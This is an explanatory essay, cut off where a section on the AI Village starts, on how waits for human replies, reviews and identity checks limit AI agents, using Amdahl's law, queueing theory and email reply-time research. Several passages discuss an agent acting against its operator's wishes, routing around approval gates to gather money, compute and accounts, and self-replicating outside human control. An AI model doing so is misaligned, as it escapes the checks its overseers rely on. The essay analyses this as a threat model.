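# Human response times and institutional processing as limits on AI agent autonomy

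## Working time, waiting time and why the difference matters

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, filling in web forms and sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Businesses already use agents in many fields. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the people who build them and counted 26 fields of use, led by technology, finance and corporate services. An agent can often finish in minutes what takes a person hours, but many projects also contain steps that only somebody else can complete, such as replying to a question or checking a customer's identity, and a faster agent does not speed these up. How much these steps hold agents back affects both the economic gain to expect from them and how quickly an agent acting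 against its owner's wishes could gather money, computing power and accounts.

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to build a small web service where customers can see what is in stock and pay a deposit. The shop owner is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and sets what it may do. The agent can write the code itself, but it needs an account with a payment company, which verifies the identity of each new business customer. It also cannot write the last part of the program until the wholesaler tells it the format of the stock list. It then sends the finished code as a pull request to the freelance developer who looks after the shop's website. A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone with authority to merge it into the project or reject it.

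The durations for these steps are invented but ordinary. The agent takes 90 minutes to write the first part of the code and 30 to write the last part. The payment company takes a day, and the wholesaler takes three. The developer opens the pull request 20 hours after it arrives and reads it in ten minutes.

The agent's working time, spent computing and acting, is then two hours. The project's calendar time, from start to end, is 92 hours and 40 minutes: three days until the wholesaler answers, half an hour of coding, and 20 hours and ten minutes for the review. The remaining 90 hours and 40 minutes are waiting time, during which the project cannot advance because someone outside it has yet to act.

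A gate is a step that stays incomplete until a person or institution outside the agent acts. The wait at a gate consists of queue time, before anyone takes up the request, and handling time, which is spent deciding it. For the developer in the example, the queue lasts 20 hours and the handling ten minutes. Handling can be about that short in real reviews too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had the maintainers of one of its own code repositories grade proposed changes as if they were reviewing pull requests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took an average of 3.5 minutes per change, not counting any time a change lay unread.

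The payment company's check is missing from the sum because it ends long before the wholesaler replies. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the shortest possible calendar time. If the agent wrote all of its code instantly, the service would be ready only 30 minutes sooner. It would help more to have three wholesalers able to supply the same list, because the agent would need only the first reply. This is called an any-of gate. If both the developer and a security specialist had to approve the code, the pull request would face an all-of gate, and the slower of the two would set the wait. If the shop already had a payment account that the agent was free to use, there would be no gate at that step. An agent's standing access is the set of accounts, credentials, budgets and permissions it can use without a new approval.

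METR's own testing routine is a real example of the same gap. To test a new model, METR launches about 1,000 runs, which in theory take about a day. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, because staff arrange access to the model, adjust the software around it, repair tasks and restart runs, and several human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. The model under test is waiting throughout these steps, even though staff are working for much of that time.

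### Gates that delay and gates that refuse

The waits described so far all ended, but some never do. The payment company's identity check is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a bank or other provider verifies a customer's identity and assesses their risk before or during service. It ties an account to a person or a registered company. An agent is neither, so it may never pass if it applies in its own name. If it applies on the shop owner's behalf, with the owner's papers and consent, the same check delays it by a day.

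An institution that wants someone to hold liable has a legal reason to insist on a human applicant. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper in favour of keeping people involved in agents' work, points out that fully autonomous agents are not formally accountable under existing law, so it is hard to say whether the developer or the deployer must answer for a harmful decision.

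The distinction between delay and refusal matters for any estimate of how far waiting limits agents. Delays can be added up in hours, but a refusal closes a route, and the agent must find another, find a person to apply on its behalf, or stop. Many gates can impose either. A reviewer who rejects a pull request with comments adds another round of work and waiting, while one who rejects the whole idea ends the project.

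### What a time horizon measures

The best-known figures for what agents can do alone come in hours, and it is tempting to read them as calendar time. They are time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which range from a one-second choice between files to work of 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted a curve to the results:

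$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}\,(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed the task, and $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the 50% horizon. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so the probability of success is $\sigma(0)$, or one half.

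The only task duration in this formula is the time a human takes. METR does not report the agent's own running time, because it varies greatly with the company that serves the model and with the exact set-up. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can be left alone for two hours. The unit can also mislead, because Kwa and colleagues count a "month" as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours. The calendar figure includes nights and weekends, when, in an ordinary job, other people's answers are often pending.

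The tasks themselves also involve no waiting for other people. Kwa and colleagues state that none requires cooperating or competing with humans or other agents, and that the environment typically changes only when the agent changes it. A program does all the scoring. The researchers rated most of the tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as real-time coordination. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. This figure measures how much harder messy tasks are for agents, but not how much longer tasks take when they require asking someone.

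METR has since noted that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, and that its suite has no task with several turns of exchange with a person. It therefore cannot say whether a model with a three-year horizon could carry out a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. We can use a horizon to estimate which gate-free stretches of a project an agent is likely to complete, but to estimate the project's calendar time we must add the time spent waiting at the gates.

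Even as a measure of difficulty, the horizon has become hard to measure accurately for the most capable models. As of August 2026, the newest model in METR's log was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it on 8 May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The news site The Decoder reported the estimate as at least 16 hours in "METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos" (May 2026). Some forecasters now leave such values out. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, excludes every model above 16 hours from its trend fit. Estimates below 16 hours were also imprecise. METR gave the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

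The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

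### How fast agents are

The contrast between working and waiting assumes that agents work quickly. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A single action can be slow, but METR attributes much of the agents' speed to taking fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and people on 50 tasks in which the screen keeps changing while the agent thinks. Twenty are games and 30 are imitations of commercial websites, with live auctions and seats that sell out. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72.0% of game attempts and the best agent in 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%.

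That web result rests on little human data. The 27 participants, recruited online, made five attempts at each task, so 7.3% is 11 successes in 150. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules, despite having unlimited time to read the instructions before starting. Someone who books cinema seats on the same site every week might do far better. The result is still evidence against the simple view that agents are fast and people are slow, since agents did better where understanding detailed instructions mattered and worse where reaction time mattered.

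Another comparison in the same study isolates the effect of thinking time. At its high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks when the environment was frozen while the model computed, but only 14.0% when the clock kept running. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 12.5 seconds on its first decision and ran out of time. Delays of this size matter when an opportunity closes within seconds, but they are negligible compared with a review that takes a day.

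Businesses mostly use agents where seconds do not matter. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of deployed agents had response limits of minutes or longer, and teams interviewed for the study said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than the human baseline. One of these agents helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and obtain it, which speeds up the paperwork, but the clinicians still have to wait for the insurer's decision. In the same study, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps would take between half a minute and two minutes at the pace of the agents in *Realtime-Bench*, though steps in business software may take longer. Organisations chose these limits, giving up capability for control and reliability. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and predates the current models, so the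 percentages are better evidence of how operators think than of how common the practice is now.

### Whether slow surroundings limit fast minds

The idea that the outside world limits a fast mind is older than today's AI agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a mind that does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. To a mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the idea in a forecast in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He asked how much more gets done when intelligence grows and everything else stays the same, and listed limits including the speed of the outside world, missing data, and constraints from humans such as laws. He expected millions of AI copies, each working at ten to 100 times human speed, to produce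 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, a speedup of about ten times.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, locate the limit in institutions. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption, which moves at the speed at which people and organisations change their habits and rules. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did when factories switched to electricity. Unlike Bostrom's limit, which would remain even if every office answered at once, theirs depends on how quickly institutions change, and it would remain even if models stopped improving.

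A simple reply to all this is that a capable agent will choose routes with few gates. Two of the same writers partly agree. Bostrom expected a very fast mind to prefer digital objects to physical ones because the physical world is so slow, and Amodei thought that intelligence would increasingly find ways around the other bottlenecks, though some would never dissolve. The strength of the reply depends on how much freedom the agent's goal allows. The shop owner's agent has almost none, because it needs an answer from one particular wholesaler and approval from one particular developer. An agent told only to earn money can drop any plan that involves a slow counterparty and try another. But a route without gates may also pay less or break the law, and some resources have a gate on every route to them. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, and settling that part requires listing what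 agents might want and checking what each item requires.

That inventory matters because of the concern about loss of control. Kwa and colleagues list "self-replication and adaptation outside human control" among the dangerous things that sufficiently capable systems could do. This means copying themselves to other computers and continuing to run there against their developers' wishes. To do that for long, an agent would need computing power, money to pay for it, and accounts for obtaining both. Requiring a person to approve each of these slows the agent and gives someone a chance to notice and refuse. Without such approvals, only the agent's working time limits it. The people who would have to stop the agent also face delays, because someone must read the alert, find out whether it is serious and reach a colleague with the authority to shut the system down.

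## How waiting limits the gain from speed

Faster work can shorten a project by at most the time the work used to take, so the gain depends on how much of the project's calendar time was spent working rather than waiting.

A hypothetical project involves eight hours of work and three waits for other parties. A provider takes 48 hours to approve an account, a supplier takes 24 hours to answer a question, and a reviewer takes four hours to return the finished work. Hours are counted day and night, and each step starts when the one before it ends. The project takes 84 hours, of which 76 are waiting time.

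### The speed-up formula

Call the original calendar time $T$ and the waiting share of it $w$. Waiting takes $wT$ hours and work takes $(1-w)T$. If the work becomes $s$ times faster, it takes $(1-w)T/s$, while the waiting stays as it was. The speed-up $S$ is the old calendar time divided by the new one, so $T$ cancels out:

$$S = \frac{T}{wT + (1-w)T/s} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

As $s$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, and $S$ approaches $1/w$ but cannot exceed it.

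In the example, $w$ is 76/84, or about 0.905. An agent that works 50 times as fast does the eight hours of work in 9.6 minutes, which cuts the project from 84 hours to about 76.2, a speed-up of 1.10. Instant work would give 1.105. Doubling the speed saves four hours, and any further increase can save at most four more. Getting the account approved in 40 hours instead of 48 would save as much time as making the work instant.

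Other projects wait less. If waiting takes up half of the calendar time, the same agent speeds the project up 1.96 times, out of a possible 2. If waiting takes up a tenth, the speed-up is 8.5 times, out of a possible 10. Even a project that waits for only 1% of its calendar time speeds up 34 times, well short of the agent's 50, so small waits that matter little today become important once the work is very fast.

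The formula is called Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against computers built from many processors. He observed that 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so housekeeping alone would cap the gain at five to seven times. The formula gives nearly the same range, because $1/w$ is 5 for a share of 20% and 7.5 for a share of 13.3%. Amdahl's paper has no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the formula out, with the number of processors in place of $s$, to object to how people used it.

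Amdahl's bottleneck was part of the machine's own work, so a faster processor could shorten it, and he advised engineers to raise sequential speed by nearly as much as parallel speed. An agent waiting for an account approval has nothing to compute, so a better model or faster chips will not shorten the wait. If the reviewer in the example reads for half an hour, the other three and a half of the four hours are queue time. The agent can do little to reduce that time, but the reviewer's employer could remove most of it even if nobody read faster.

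*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the argument from machines to people, treating agents as the processors and human thought about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the serial share. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law directly by dividing tasks among teams of language models and timing them. Teams gained almost nothing on highly serial tasks and stayed well below the theoretical limit even on highly parallel ones, which supports reading the formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast. However, the models performed the serial steps themselves, so the experiment is closer to Amdahl's case than to waiting for a supplier.

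People often mistake the speedup of one part of a job for the speedup of the whole. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, replied that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old and standard economic assumptions hold. He gave this as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagree. A doubling would be far less than eightfold but far more than the example project's 1.10, which suggests that researchers at an AI company spend a much smaller share of their time waiting for outsiders than people on the example project do.

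### When waits run side by side

The total of 84 hours is correct only if each step starts after the previous one ends. People often work in this order only out of habit, and could send the requests at the same time. If they do, adding up the steps overstates the calendar time, which should instead be calculated from the critical path (the longest chain of dependent steps). The table compares four ways of arranging the same project.

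| Arrangement | Ordinary speed | Work 50 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything in sequence | 84 h | 76.2 h | 1.10 |
| Work first, then all three waits in parallel | 56 h | 48.2 h | 1.16 |
| Account approval first, then work, then review; question sent at the start | 60 h | 52.2 h | 1.15 |
| Account request and question sent at the start; review after the work | 48 h | 48 h | 1.00 |

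In the second arrangement, the three waits overlap, so only the longest counts and the total is 8 + 48 hours. In the third, the agent cannot begin without the account. The supplier's answer arrives during the approval, so waiting for it adds nothing to the total.

The last arrangement is the best, and the agent's speed makes no difference in it. The account approval takes 48 hours, while work and review together take 12, so they finish 36 hours before the approval. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a faster generator of chip designs may save no time if its output was already ready before a compulsory review.

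The formula overestimates the speed-up here. At ordinary speed the project has eight hours of work and 40 of waiting, so $w$ is 0.83 and the predicted speed-up is 1.20. The true value is 1, because the waiting grows to 47.8 hours as the work shrinks. The formula holds only when work and waiting alternate.

The rows also show how much the order of steps matters. A person who sends two requests on the first morning and then works at an ordinary pace finishes in 48 hours, while an infinitely fast agent that takes each step in turn needs 76 hours.

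When reviews happen only at set times, the gain from speed is uneven. Suppose the reviewer is a committee that meets once a week. Saving almost eight hours of work brings the decision forward by a week if the proposal would otherwise have just missed a meeting, but makes no difference if it would have been ready in time anyway. The average speed-up across many such projects can be respectable even though most of them end on the same day as before.

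### Asking many people at once

Writing a request takes an agent almost no effort, so it can send 20 where a person would send one. If each recipient answers within a day with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ recipients answers within that day is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 20% and $n$ = 20, this is about 99%. An agent can therefore get a prompt reply reliably at an any-of gate, where one answer is enough, even if each recipient is unlikely to answer that day.

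With an all-of gate, by contrast, each added signatory lowers the chance of approval within the day. The chance that all $n$ people sign in that time is $p^n$, so five required sign-offs, each 80% likely, give $0.8^5$, or about 33%. To have an 80% chance of collecting all five, each signatory would have to be about 96% likely to sign in time. An agent cannot improve these odds by sending more requests.

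The same percentages can be converted to average waits by assuming that an answer is equally likely to come in any hour, however long the request has been waiting. With a 20% chance of a reply per day, the average wait is about four and a half days for one recipient, but only five and a half hours for the first reply from 20. At the gate that requires all five signatures, one signature takes 15 hours on average and the last of the five takes 34.

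Both results assume that recipients respond independently, which is often untrue. Suppose the 20 recipients are companies that use the same blocklist of suspicious senders, and there is a 30% chance that the agent's address is on it, in which case nobody answers. Each company can still have a 20% chance of answering overall, but the chance of at least one answer falls from 99% to 70%, and sending a thousand more requests to companies that use the blocklist would not raise it above 70%.

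An overloaded reviewer has a similar effect. Twenty requests to different departments may all go to one compliance officer, and if she is away for the day, none of them will be answered that day. In the extreme case, all 20 requests succeed or fail together, so sending them gives the same 20% chance of success as sending one.

Recipients may also notice that a request was sent to many people. A supplier who would have answered a single question may ignore it on learning that 19 competitors received the same text. The probability $p$ then falls as $n$ rises. If $p$ drops from 20% to 2%, 20 requests give a 33% chance of at least one answer, whereas five requests at 20% give a 67% chance. Someone who notices may also look more closely at who is asking, so an agent acting without permission risks discovery as well as delay.

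When every signatory must approve, dependence between them can make a quick approval more likely. If five signatories share an office and do their paperwork on the same mornings, the chance of getting all five signatures within a day rises from 33%, the figure if they act independently, towards the 80% chance of getting any one of them. Dependence can also make the approval less reliable. Wang points out that several AI models reviewing the same design may share training data or a mistaken specification, so their agreement does not add confidence in the way that independent trials would. Five approvals from nearly identical reviewers may provide no more assurance than one.

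### Why queues grow before they are full

Sending 20 requests to get one answer also leaves up to 19 people reading requests that produce nothing useful. If many agents do this, waits get longer because each request has more requests ahead of it.

The simplest model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and handling times that vary around an average $m$. (Technically, the gaps between arrivals and the handling times both follow exponential distributions.) The load $\rho$ is the arrival rate multiplied by $m$, which is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is

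$$W = \frac{m}{1-\rho}$$

Of this, $m$ is handling time and the rest is queue time. With half an hour of handling per request, the formula gives these waits, in hours of the reviewer's working time:

| Load | Average time to an answer | Requests on hand, on average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 h | 1 |
| 80% | 2.5 h | 4 |
| 87.5% | 4 h | 7 |
| 90% | 5 h | 9 |
| 95% | 10 h | 19 |
| 99% | 50 h | 99 |

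When a reviewer's load rises from 80% to 90%, the number of requests on hand more than doubles, though *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026) remarks that managers tend to think of the higher load as only slightly worse. The number grows this quickly because requests come in clusters, and a reviewer can clear a cluster only in spare time. With 20% of the day free, ten hours of backlog take 50 hours to clear. With 5% free, they take 200 hours, and new clusters arrive in the meantime. Quiet hours do not make up for this, since a reviewer cannot use them to review requests that have not arrived yet.

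The four-hour review in the example fits a reviewer who receives 1.75 requests an hour and could handle two, a load of 87.5%. The four hours are ordinary clock time, as before. If agents in the organisation now finish work sooner and send 10% more requests, the load rises to 96% and the average review takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. The 50-fold faster agent had saved 7 hours and 50 minutes, but the longer review adds 9 hours and 20 minutes. The project now takes about 85.5 hours, longer than it did before anyone had a faster agent. With 15% more requests, the load would exceed 100% and the queue would keep growing, so there would be no average wait.

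Rejected work adds to the reviewer's load, as new projects do, and an agent can resubmit it within minutes. If 1.4 new changes arrive per hour and the reviewer sends back 20% of everything she reads, she reads 1.4/0.8 = 1.75 changes an hour, the load assumed above. If she has to send back 30%, she reads 1.4/0.7 = 2 an hour, which is the most she can handle, even though no new projects have started.

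How much handling times vary also matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that either does tasks itself or reviews AI drafts, some of whose errors slip through and return as repair work. They start from a standard result for the average queue time $W_q$, given here for a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour:

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot m$$

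Here $c$ is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. In the simpler model above, $c$ is 1 and the middle factor disappears. In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand with little variation ($c^2$ = 0.10). With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, but the times vary more because most tasks need only half an hour of checking while a few come back needing hours of repairs ($c^2$ = 1.25). If tasks arrive at 0.5 per hour, the formula gives an average queue time of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the wait is shorter with AI, at about three hours compared with five by hand, because a nearly overloaded team benefits more from any saving in average time. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks per hour. The inputs are assumed rather than measured, so the example shows that faster drafts can lengthen a queue but not how often this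 happens.

Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewers respond to congestion. When every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, it becomes rational to skip the drafts that look safe. In one of their calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts makes each minute of review delay the others so much more that the threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A queue can therefore keep moving because reviewers are leaving drafts unchecked.

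Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck in its own work, and developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that the volume of pull requests had slowed reviews. Work can also pile up outside the organisation. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the constraint on defence moved from finding flaws to patching them.

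A queue recovers only if the extra load is temporary. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, shows that temporary excess demand adds at most its own size to the backlog, while demand that stays above capacity makes the backlog grow without bound. If demand doubles every year and review capacity stays the same, the share of requests admitted must halve each year to keep the backlog bounded. Wang reaches a similar conclusion for chip design, where agents can propose more variants than engineers and testing tools can examine. Proposals then increase while accepted changes decrease, unless something filters the proposals first.

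### How far the limit holds

The most serious objection to the calculation is that an agent need not sit idle for 76 hours. Gustafson raised the same objection to Amdahl's formula. He and his colleagues ran three scientific programs with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8% on a computer with 1,024 processors. The formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021 because they had enlarged the problem to suit the machine. Gustafson argued that people given a bigger machine run a bigger problem, and that the serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow with the problem.

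Many agents can use their waits this way. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, 15 of 20 deployed systems could run asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. If another project is always available, a person working through the 84 hours of the example can do the work of 10.5 projects, and the 50-fold faster agent can do the work of 525. The agent's output is 50 times higher, even though each project still takes 76 hours. The ceiling of $1/w$ therefore applies to how soon one project ends and does not limit how many projects an agent can have under way.

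Gustafson's solution of taking on more work as speed increases is less effective for gates than for computers, because many gates require a separate approval for each project. At half an hour each, 525 reviews would take about 262 hours, enough to keep three reviewers busy around the clock. By contrast, a single account approval from the provider may cover all 525 projects, much as Gustafson's programs needed loading only once. How far an agent can expand its output therefore depends on which approvals it can reuse.

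An agent gains less by working during the waits when it has only one project. It can prepare for several possible answers from the supplier and discard the versions it does not need. This removes at most eight hours of work from the critical path, and the waits still take 76 hours.

Reordering the steps saves more time, as the table of arrangements showed, and it also changes the limit, which is now set by the longest chain of gates that really depend on one another. In the example, that chain is the 48-hour account approval, so the original 84 hours can be shortened by at most a factor of 1.75, however fast the agent is. Finding the chain takes judgement about which dependencies are real. An agent can ask a question before it needs the answer, but a reviewer cannot approve unwritten code, and a bank will not open an account for a company that does not exist yet.

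The model's weakest assumption is that waits are fixed, because organisations respond to queues. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that the share of pull requests receiving any human review at one software company fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. Wang calculates the effect of such changes for a hypothetical project with 20 units of design work, 70 of verification and 10 of coordination. Making the design work 20 times faster makes the whole project 1.23 times faster. Reusing enough earlier test results to avoid three quarters of the verification as well raises the speed-up to 3.08, even after adding four units of bookkeeping. A forecast that combines today's share of waiting time with future agent speeds will therefore be too pessimistic where approvers have a reason to shorten the wait, and too optimistic where too many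 requests lead them to add checks or stop accepting requests.

How much a wait can shrink depends on what it consists of. Queue time can almost vanish if an organisation adds reviewers or lets software decide routine cases. Handling time is harder to shorten unless reviewers check less carefully. Extra staff or better software cannot shorten waiting periods set by a rule. Anthropic gives the example of an election, which even a far more intelligent system could not hold sooner than the constitution allows.

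## Waiting for people to reply

When an agent needs an answer from one particular person, its request goes on that person's to-do list, and a manager can't assign more staff to answer it. People answer what seems urgent or easy and leave the rest, whatever order the messages arrived in. Most replies therefore come quickly, but some take days or weeks, and many messages never get a reply.

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello et al., 2015) studied two million Yahoo users and 16 billion emails over several months. It measured reply times among 1.3 million pairs of people who had each sent the other at least five replies. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and the most common reply time was two minutes. A few very late replies raised the mean to 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours.

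These figures contradict the earlier assumption that an unanswered question has the same chance of being answered every hour, which was used to turn daily chances into average waits. If that assumption held for these users, a median of 47 minutes would imply a mean of 68 minutes, and fewer than one reply in a billion would take longer than a day, but nearly one in ten may take that long. The difference matters most when questions are asked one after another. A project with ten such questions would spend an average of eight days waiting, although the typical reply takes less than an hour.

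Kooti and colleagues found that messages received at night or at the weekend got slower replies. The median reply time was 28 minutes from phones and 62 minutes from desktop computers, and an attachment raised the median from 32 minutes to 56. The best single predictor was how fast the same person had replied before. But a program given 83 such features was only about 56% accurate at sorting replies into three equal groups (under 15 minutes, 15 to 164 minutes, and longer), where guessing would be 33% accurate. An agent writing to someone for the first time has no reply history to use, so it would predict reply times less accurately.

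### A to-do list as a queue

*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) offers an explanation based on priorities. In its model, a person has a list with a fixed number of tasks, each with a random priority $x$ between 0 and 1. At every step, the person does the highest-priority task with probability $p$, and otherwise picks a task at random. A new task with a new random priority then replaces the finished one.

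If $p$ is close to 0, the person ignores priorities and very long waits are rare. Serving tasks in order of arrival also makes long waits rare, provided no single task takes extremely long. If $p$ is close to 1, most new tasks get done at once, while a task of low priority stays on the list as newer ones overtake it. The chance of waiting a time $\tau$ then falls off as

$$P(\tau) \propto \tau^{-1}$$

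Under this rule, a wait is as likely to last one to ten hours as ten to 100 hours. This pattern appears even when the list has only two tasks.

Barabási derived the rule from a slightly different version of the model, in which the chance of doing a task at any given step is proportional to $x^\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ means that the person follows priorities more strictly. The average wait for a task of priority $x$ is one divided by that chance, so it is proportional to $x^{-\gamma}$. If $\rho(x)$ describes how common each priority is, the waits are distributed as

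$$P(\tau) \sim \frac{\rho(\tau^{-1/\gamma})}{\tau^{1+1/\gamma}}$$

As $\gamma$ grows, $1/\gamma$ goes to zero and the numerator becomes a constant, leaving only $1/\tau$. The long waits therefore do not depend on how a person assigns priorities, which would explain why people with very different jobs show similar patterns. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* extended the argument to letters, web browsing, library visits and stock trading.

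The email evidence for the theory was limited. Barabási showed that one user's reply times fitted the $1/\tau$ curve and did not depend on the length of the message received. But Kooti and colleagues, with far more data, found that longer messages got slower replies, at least up to about 200 words.

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalysed the same university's email records in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* and rejected both the curve and the model. For the 760 users who had replied to at least ten messages, a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of time, described the reply times better, even though they gave Barabási's curve a 90% prior probability of being right. They also pointed out that when $p$ is very close to 1, the model has people doing 99.9% of tasks immediately, which is unlike most real inboxes. This happens because the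 list fills up with tasks of almost no importance, and every new task outranks them.

Barabási, Goh and Vázquez, in their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, answered that their finding was the long tail, where the email records were too short to tell the two curves apart. They defended their claim about immediate replies by measuring response time from when the recipient first saw a message instead of when it arrived. If a message arrives at 9:00 and the recipient first opens her mail at 11:56 and answers at once, the sender has waited almost three hours, but the message has spent no time on her list. They estimated when a user first saw a message by using the time of the next email that user sent to anyone. With response times measured from then, one user's data showed a clear peak of immediate replies.

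A rival explanation puts more emphasis on the hours before people check their email. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, modelled people who start email sessions according to daily and weekly habits and send several messages in quick succession. The model does not use priorities. Statistical tests on 394 accounts rejected it for one user and rejected the power-law curve for 344. The session model had an advantage because it took each user's weekly rhythm from the data. It also described the gaps between the emails a person sends rather than reply times, so someone who opens her mail at nine every morning may still use priorities to decide which messages to answer.

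How an agent can get a faster reply depends on which explanation is right. If the recipient is away from her mail, the agent can shorten the wait by timing its message to arrive during her working hours. If she has seen the message and ranked it low, timing will not help, and the agent has to make the request more important or less work for her.

### Late replies and missing replies

Barabási's list never grows, so every task has a chance of being done eventually. Real inboxes can receive more than their owners can handle. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, describe a version in which tasks arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and the person completes them at a rate $\mu$, always taking the most important first. If the load $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ is above 1, a share $1 - 1/\rho$ of the tasks stays on the list for ever. Someone who gets 100 messages a day that deserve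 an answer, and has time for 80, will never answer 20 of them. The waits for tasks that do get done follow

$$P(\tau) \propto \tau^{-3/2}\, e^{-\tau/\tau_0}, \qquad \tau_0 = \frac{1}{\mu\,(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2}$$

where $\tau_0$ is roughly the point beyond which waits become rare. At five minutes per task, it is 7.5 hours of the person's working time for a load of 80%, and nearly 3,320 hours for a load of 99%. At 125% it drops back to six hours, because the tasks that would have waited longest are never done.

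The Yahoo data are consistent with this. Overloaded people mostly leave emails unanswered rather than reply more slowly. As the number of emails received in a day rose to about 100, the share that people answered fell from about 25% to less than 5%, but the replies they did send came faster. Much of that mail was advertising and needed no answer, but Kooti and colleagues found the same decline when they counted only messages from people the user had written to.

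A sender cannot tell a late reply from one that will never come, and how long to wait depends on how likely the recipient is to answer. Suppose that 10% of replies take longer than a day. If an acquaintance answers 90% of messages, the chance of an answer after a day of silence is still 47%. If a stranger answers 5%, the chance is about half a percent. After a day, an agent should give the acquaintance more time, but it should stop waiting for the stranger and write to someone else.

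The 47-minute median is therefore of little use for unsolicited messages. It comes from people who already wrote to each other and counts only messages that got a reply. With strangers, the figure that matters is the response rate, the share of delivered messages that get any answer. At a rate of 2%, an agent would have to write to 35 people for an even chance of at least one reply, and it would make little difference whether that reply took ten minutes or three hours.

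### The AI Village experiments

The AI Village is a project that the non-profit Sage started in April 2025. It gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and publishes what they do. Several of the goals required strangers to respond.

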